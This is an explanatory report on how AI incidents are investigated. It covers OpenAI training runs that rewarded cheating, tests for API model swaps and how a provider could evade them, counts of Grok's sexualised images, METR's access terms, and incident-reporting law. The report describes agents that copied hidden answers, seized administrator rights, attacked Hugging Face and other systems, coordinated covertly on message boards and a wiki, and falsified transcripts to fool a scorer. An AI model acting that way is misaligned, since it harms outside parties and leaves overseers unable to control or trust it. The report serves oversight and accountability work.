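The old version was less sycophantic, so something in the update must have been responsible, but it is much less certain which change it was. To find out, OpenAI could have trained a version with each of the eight combinations of the three changes and measured sycophancy in each. OpenAI reported no such experiment in its account, and described its explanation as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part".

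The responsible examples could also be hard to find. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports that another group found sycophancy spread so widely through preference data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the dataset. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that model diffing might have caught the problem before release. That seems optimistic, since Minder and colleagues found so little trace of ordinary chat training.

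OpenAI had better evidence when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of datasets, the reward for this personality favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same training task. This shows directly that training rewarded the habit. The claim that the habit then spread to other personalities rests on mentions rising there at the same time as they rose under "Nerdy". OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the account contains no before-and-after test of the correction.

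### Cheating in OpenAI's training runs

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation attempts. It found that some of the behaviour seen in July had earned rewards during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent reached the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow this. That agent gained administrator rights, used them to change the time and was also rewarded.

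Cheating of various kinds became more common over the training runs behind the models in the incident, although most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure rose during one of the runs that contributed to the main research model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

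Reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded actions more common, so the rewards probably explain part of the rise in cheating. But models also become more capable during training, so an agent no more inclined to cheat than before could still find more ways to do it.

The link between these rewards and the July attack is less certain. OpenAI says that rewarded communication in training "likely" made it easier for agents to think of using the package store as a message board. The research model had also been in training while earlier agents were using the store for messages and internet access, which makes the explanation more plausible. The evaluation also contributed. Its 898 tasks include 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

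OpenAI could try to identify which attempts taught the behaviour, but current attribution methods may not be reliable enough. Nautiyal trained a small model to respond to one nonsense word with another, and rewarded it for doing so in known attempts. In a closely matched experiment, retraining without those attempts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect. The attribution methods found the rewarded attempts at over four times the chance rate, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, worked about as well. Scores for individual attempts also changed when Nautiyal generated new samples from the same model, in one case from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This was one small model with an artificial behaviour, but a real behaviour with many causes would probably be harder to trace.

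A more convincing test would start from a checkpoint saved before cheating rose and continue training twice, once with the original rewards and once without rewards for cheating. Both models would then take the same evaluation several times. If the second model attacked infrastructure much less often, OpenAI would have evidence that rewarding cheating helped cause the attacks. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

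In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that giving the models the system prompt and harness from its products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the setup of the July evaluation made such attempts much more likely, but it does not show how much the training rewards contributed.

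## What can outsiders establish without the provider's help?

OpenAI could test its explanation of the July attack by retraining a model. Customers, journalists and regulators cannot do that, and they usually cannot read the logs either. With only black-box access, they mostly use four methods:

| Method | What the investigator does | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | Sends chosen prompts many times | The system now behaves this way, at roughly this rate, on these prompts |
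| Test accounts | Acts as a particular kind of user | The system allows such a user to do this |
| Public outputs | Collects and classifies what the system has published | The system produced roughly this much in this period |
| Surrogate model | Builds an imitation and examines that | A possible cause, which still needs a test on the real system |

Test accounts let an investigator control the information a system receives about its user. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice*, the British communications regulator planned to use its own accounts and devices in February and March 2026 to study the social network X and its built-in chatbot, Grok. In an earlier project, researchers set up app-store accounts for fictional children of different ages. If two accounts differ only in the stated age, a consistent difference in what they can access probably comes from the age. A single test can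 also prove that a safeguard fails. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after the user said those people did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Such tests provide little evidence of how often ordinary users get the same result.

Surrogate models may reveal more, but their findings are harder to defend. The investigator collects many of the original system's inputs and outputs, trains a model to reproduce its behaviour, and can then inspect that model freely. But a surrogate that matches the original on nearly all ordinary prompts may differ on the rare ones that caused the incident. It also cannot show whether the fault was in the original model or in its input, which was the regulator's difficulty in the financial example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list measuring the uncertainty of surrogate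 findings as one of the field's open problems.

### Is the API still serving the same model?

Many companies use a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns text. The provider could replace the model, or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save money), and the customer would see only slightly different answers. Because answers also vary between runs of the same model, one changed answer doesn't prove that the provider changed the model.

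*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats comparing an API with a reference as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. For an open-weight model, the reference is a copy running on a machine the auditor controls. For a closed model, it can be a set of answers saved earlier from the same API, but then the test can only show that something has changed since.

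The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two API answers to it, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function *k* scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple one that counts the positions where both answers have the same character or token.

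Suppose two reference answers match at 30% of positions on average, two API answers at 34%, and one of each at 27%. The MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero. To test whether 0.10 could be due to chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than ten of those thousand splits give an MMD of at least 0.10, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

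In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It could also detect light fine-tuning, even on prompts unrelated to the training. Real APIs often return plain text instead of separate tokens, which makes the comparison harder. On plain text, the test still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. A provider trying to save money might well make that swap, so passing the test once is fairly weak evidence of honesty.

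In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (one provider's version of one model) from nine companies, all offering Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as faithful if it matched the weights at either of two common levels of precision. Eleven endpoints matched neither: all four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. An audit on one set of prompts cost from under two cents to 93 cents. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the four companies with no flagged endpoints. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

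An endpoint can be flagged without running a different model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the published samples suggest that a lower temperature setting may be the reason. Three of Perplexity's continuations of one text all cited the same publisher and year, while the reference answers varied. A difference also doesn't always mean worse answers. On coding problems, the MMD was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

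The results are more than two years old, and the services tested have since changed. The results are still a good example of what a black-box test can prove, which is that two sets of answers differ by more than chance.

### Newer tests and how a provider could defeat them

Sending the same 25 prompts ten times each is an unusual pattern, and a provider that recognised it could pass the test by sending those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to avoid this. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the API and many from a genuine local copy, scores them all, and records where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks from many different prompts should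 be spread evenly. A cluster at one end suggests a different model. Since no prompt has to be repeated, the queries can look like ordinary use.

Methods that need a local copy of the model can't be used on closed models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, which needs only the API's output. It searches for "border inputs", prompts where the model is nearly undecided between two next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can shift how often it picks each token, so the auditor requests very short answers to these prompts at intervals and checks whether the proportions have changed. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes, B3IT cost a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box method.

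That sensitivity probably makes alarms harder to interpret. Rounding differences between chips can also tip a near-tie, so new hardware may trigger an alarm even if the model hasn't changed. The server faults Anthropic found in 2025 would have been worth detecting this way, but an outsider could not have distinguished them from an update. Frequent checks also add false alarms, as they do with drift tests.

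A provider can evade detection more effectively by replacing the model for only some requests. Because MMD is a squared distance, sending one request in ten to a cheaper model reduces the expected signal to a hundredth of that from a complete swap. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. An honest provider's choices, such as a different temperature or a hidden system prompt, tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model. Partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged but adds a few that remain very unlikely under the claimed model, and the method looks for those. In tests on real API answers and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few queries and did better than adapted versions of the two earlier approaches.

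None of these methods can rule out that the provider treats the auditor's account differently from other customers'. The best protection is probably to run the test through several customers' ordinary accounts.

Resellers are easier to check, because the official API can serve as the reference even for closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The researchers applied Model Equality Testing to eight model configurations from three such services, and also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that guesses which model produced a set of answers. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions. The results of the two methods broadly agreed, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. The researchers warn that passing the test does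 not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts they tried.

These methods help investigate a past incident only if somebody saved answers beforehand. The advisory firm in the earlier example could have stored 250 answers on the day it launched its agent, at little cost, and compared them with new ones after the complaints began. Without either such a sample or version attestation, a test run today shows only how the current model behaves, which may differ from how the model behaved at the time of the incident.

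### Counting Grok's images

Grok has a public account on X, so outsiders could investigate it from its outputs alone. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it published the results as replies. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

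Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 images without filtering for content and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite record whether each showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing (Bouchaud, 2026, *Grok Unleashed*). The Times used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample and combined AI classification with manual review.

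| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
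| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The differences are not surprising, because the three groups counted different things on different days. But all three found that a large share of what Grok published was of this kind.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised. CCDH applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images to get 3,002,712. This estimate is far less exact than it looks. Sampling alone adds an error of only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images, but classification errors can matter much more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), a news item on the study, reports that CCDH's classifier had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that qualify. With that score, the true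 share could be as low as 59% if every error was a wrongly flagged image, or as high as 72% if every error was a missed one, which gives a range of 2.7 to 3.3 million images.

The estimate for children is based on much less evidence. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, and extrapolated to 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for uncertainty about how old the AI-generated figures are meant to be. AI Forensics had found only 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing in a sample of the same size. However, AI Forensics' sample came mostly from before the peak, and Bouchaud manually checked only the 2% of images in which Gemini had classified someone as 18 or younger, so the count would exclude any child Gemini misclassified as an adult.

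AI Forensics did not describe its sample as random, and 8,500 users had requested its 20,000 images, so a few heavy users could have influenced the result. Bouchaud checked the main shares by hand on 100 images, enough to detect a gross error but with a margin of about ten percentage points. The study's most useful finding may be that about 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that in 97.5% of those the person asking was not the author of the original post. This supports the view that many people were altering other people's pictures. It does not establish whether there was consent in each case, and, as SpaceDaily noted, CCDH did not estimate how many images were made without it.

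Such figures tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's number was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its category was broader than the legal one. AI Forensics made a similar mistake with its own data. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes 50,000 posts asking Grok for images, but in the original report these were posts that mentioned Grok for any reason, and at least a quarter of them asked for an image.

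Repeating the measurement can also show whether a remedy worked. X limited image generation on the network to paying users around January 9 and announced further restrictions the following week. By January 13 and 14, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. AI Forensics took this as a sign of new safeguards, which is likely, but the payment rule had also changed who was making requests. Verified users had gone from making 22% of image requests to making nearly all of them. Grok's separate website and app were still producing much more explicit material, most of it out of public view, so the fall on X covers only part of the system.

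### What regulators did with the findings

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, three days before AI Forensics published its report. On January 8, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The order was probably the most important step for later inquiries, because it protected evidence that outsiders couldn't collect. Ofcom opened its case on January 12, and California's attorney general followed two days later. Malaysia and Indonesia also blocked Grok.

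The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding Grok's features to the platform. Outsiders cannot answer either question by counting images. But Vergnolle found relevant evidence in X's three public annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. As of December 3, 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision.

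Ofcom's case is also still open, with no finding yet. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in October, reports that the regulator has used its formal powers to gather extensive information and has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

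Collecting public outputs also depends on whether the platform tolerates it. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit, into sexualised images on the network. X's owner, Elon Musk, sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier data collection. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to data.

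### Crash data from a Tesla

Sometimes an outsider holds part of the system. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find that data.

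The plaintiffs had access to the car's Autopilot computer. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that they brought in a hacker known as greentheonly, who had extracted data from damaged Teslas before. He found the crash data in a copy of the computer's storage, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla's servers soon after the collision. Tesla then found its own copy. Recovering stored files like this is closer to ordinary digital forensics than to recovering a running model from memory.

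The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected as it approached the junction, and argued that Autopilot should have warned the driver or braked. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The company denied hiding the data but said it had handled the matter clumsily. On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

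### What access would have added

If a customer suspects a model swap, the provider's deployment records could replace statistical tests. The records would show which model answered each request and when it changed, whereas even the best test can only show that the answers differ. The customer would have to trust the records, though, so testing would still have some value as a check on them.

In the Grok case, the scale of the problem attracted the most attention, and it was the finding to which access to xAI's records would have added least. The images were public, and three separate counts established the scale within weeks. xAI's logs could have shown which requests Grok refused, which images users made in private, and which safeguards, if any, staff had removed or considered. Internal messages might also show what the company knew before December, which matters more to the regulators'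 cases than whether the total was 2.7 or 3.3 million.

The Tesla plaintiffs needed one particular record, which testing similar cars could not have replaced. They would have had the same data years earlier if Tesla had produced its copy at the start. Because they had the hardware, they could check the company's statement that the data could not be found. API customers and people pictured on X have no such check, since outsiders normally have no computer to examine when a chatbot provider says that a log no longer exists.

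## Who investigates, and on what terms?

An investigator can get a developer's records only if the developer agrees to share them or is legally required to. Much of what the public knows about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face came from an investigation that OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research and set limits on what they could examine. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nobody required the company to publish so much detail.

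### What METR asked for and what it got

METR's *Updates* page dates its proposal for such investigations to July 28, 2026, the day before METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. METR wants developers to log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

According to The Decoder, METR would start with the behaviour. Investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for causes, such as training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one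 first if the public needs basic facts quickly.

The table compares the access METR proposed with what OpenAI granted, as Wijk and colleagues describe it:

| METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Running every model involved to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
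| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data (ablation) | Outside the agreed scope |

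The agreement listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The period ran from June 26 to July 13. The team could not investigate whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team had to paraphrase others.

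OpenAI gave the team more time than the two days first planned, and the later visits produced most of the team's transcripts. The lack of access to the model was a more serious limitation, because the team could not test its ideas about the agents' motives by experiment. OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, even for its own researchers, which was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy and the evaluation settings, someone could still run those experiments later.

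The dates also left out the takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, where agents gained full administrator access between July 13 and July 19. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13, and the transcripts support this. But no outsider has published an investigation of the takeover, which may have been more dangerous than the attacks on Hugging Face.

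The question about a wider pattern turned out to matter within two weeks of the team's report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes how OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used programming site, as another message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in evaluations. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Researchers at OpenAI had told the METR and Redwood team that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, so the team might well have found this one if the wider pattern had been in scope.

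### How independent is an invited investigator?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that Wildeford compared it to investigating a plane crash after somebody had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. His criticism of the time limit is fair, since the team had to leave most of the reading to AI, but the comparison to destroyed wreckage is less fair because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and an encrypted copy of the model.

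David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR can work only as long as developers let them in, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate. He wants dozens of people without such relationships to have as much time and access as they need. Other critics refuse to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and will decide whether to invite the team back.

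METR partly concedes Krueger's point. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they think the investigation set a strong precedent because OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was under way and gave them more data when they asked.

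The report's main findings don't look softened. The team reported that agents had falsified transcripts, and its account of the agents' motives contradicted OpenAI's. Pressure of the kind METR describes would more easily affect tone and emphasis. OpenAI also gave feedback on these, and readers cannot see earlier drafts. Money is probably a smaller problem, because METR depends on developers much more for access than for funding. It took no fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

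The right to redact was an improvement on some earlier terms. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Anthropic could veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It did not use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still influence reviewers, because they know about it while they write.

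Anthropic offered better terms for an investigation of its own agents that it announced in September 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* explains that a mistake had given Claude models internet access during cybersecurity tests, and that the models had broken into outside companies' systems. Anthropic found three such incidents by reviewing 141,006 test sessions, then discovered that it had overlooked a set of sessions containing a fourth, from January.

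METR has eight weeks for this investigation and can extend that period if Anthropic agrees. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. These terms remove two of the worst restrictions in the OpenAI case, the fixed dates and the short visits. METR had not listed a report on the investigation by November 5, so it is too early to say how well the terms worked.

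Developers have good reasons to protect some material. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation holding the full reasoning of an unreleased model would be a more attractive target. This risk is a reason to let investigators read the evidence on the developer's premises, but it does not justify restricting which questions they may ask.

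OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Its first choice is the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture would have more to lose commercially from an unwelcome finding than METR would. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such arrangements.

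### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees who can explain the data. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak wrote in a post that he had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

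Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers think OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first, and they fear it will use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR.

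OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company denies the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

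The public evidence cannot settle this, because neither side has published the communications. On October 22, METR announced the results of a three-week test that one of its employees and someone from Redwood had run on OpenAI's internal monitoring. The relationship between METR and OpenAI had therefore not visibly ended, though the work may have predated the dismissals. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, the next employee in Korbak's position will probably want written permission before answering a difficult question. Anthropic addresses this problem directly by promising that its staff may share confidential information with METR.

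The law gives such employees little protection. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include non-profit organisations such as METR.

### When must a developer report an incident?

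Nobody can investigate an incident they haven't heard about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, when some of the short-lived evidence on its side might have been gone. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

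The European Union and California both have laws that require developers to report certain incidents:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | With the high-risk rules, which EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, August 2028 |
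| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |

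Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadlines. The 15-day and two-day deadlines that Nolan attributes to it come from the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it.

The code is the most useful of these rules to an investigator because it requires an explanation as well as a notification. The developer has to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs and failed safeguards that contributed. It must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

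SB 53 has much higher thresholds for harm. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
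- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the last category could apply. The agents falsified entries in their transcripts during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that small trials of this kind did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He is probably right about the German wiki, though his claim is a little too definite for the Hugging Face attack.

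The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's involvement. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. This rule effectively gives developers with poor monitoring more time. A regulator could reduce the problem by also asking when the developer should have noticed.

### Does the research exemption cover escaped agents?

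The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents all began in internal tests. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the companies' tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

The argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells and which accounted for about 5% of the agents. The exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition poorly fits these agents, which got out of a laboratory by accident.

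The exclusion can reasonably be read narrowly, because it exists to let researchers experiment without first meeting the requirements for a product, and that reason does not extend to damage done to another company's servers. Nobody has yet tested this reading in court. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki, although the Commission would not say when it arrived. A company may file such a report as a precaution, so this doesn't show that OpenAI accepts that the law applies. According to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, which would force both companies to take a position.

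### What an air-accident investigator can do

A duty to report gives the authorities the developer's version of events, but checking that version requires the power to demand evidence. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they propose a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes.

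The NTSB can compel documents and testimony, speak to employees and hire outside experts. An airline must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes charge of them. Airlines and manufacturers can join an investigation to supply technical knowledge, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. In the Hugging Face case, similar rules would have let OpenAI's engineers explain the data without giving OpenAI control over the questions, the dates or the published findings.

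Arnold and Llerena would limit the new agency to incidents that meet clear criteria and would protect some confidential information by law. These measures address part of the developers' likely objection. A harder problem is that a developer may replace the model and its harness several times during an investigation, whereas aircraft designs change slowly. The duty to preserve evidence would need to cover the exact versions of the model and harness involved, along with the logs.

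Congress has had less success with requests. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and answer detailed questions by August 24. Representative Pat Ryan, who also signed the letter, later said that OpenAI had refused to tell them whether it knew of similar cases. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30. METR's president described the Hugging Face incident and patterns across the industry in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), and said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. METR had obtained its inside knowledge of the incident with OpenAI's permission.

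Other American measures are closer to auditing than to accident investigation. Leading developers signed an accord at the White House committing to independent auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside compliance audits from January 2028. An auditor might find that a company lacks an incident procedure but would not necessarily reconstruct a particular incident.

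The European Commission already has some of the powers that Arnold and Llerena want. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and it can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. In principle, it could obtain the access to the research model that METR lacked, unless the research exemption applies.

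### What courts require of the evidence

Investigators can publish a finding they consider probable and explain its weaknesses, but in court the other side can try to exclude the evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so American judges may soon have to decide what evidence to accept.

In US federal courts, evidence from an AI system has to pass several tests, and many states have similar rules:

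- **Authenticity.** Whoever offers a log must produce enough evidence that it is what they claim. A qualified person can certify that a copy matches the original by comparing hashes, which usually avoids the need for a live witness on that point.
- **Hearsay.** Courts generally exclude statements that people made outside court, with exceptions such as routine business records. Most courts do not treat purely machine-generated data as hearsay, because no person made the statement. A chain of thought may pass this test too, but that does not make it a reliable account of the model's reasons.
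- **Expert methods.** Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that the side calling an expert must show that the opinion is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Judges also still apply the older criteria, such as a known error rate.

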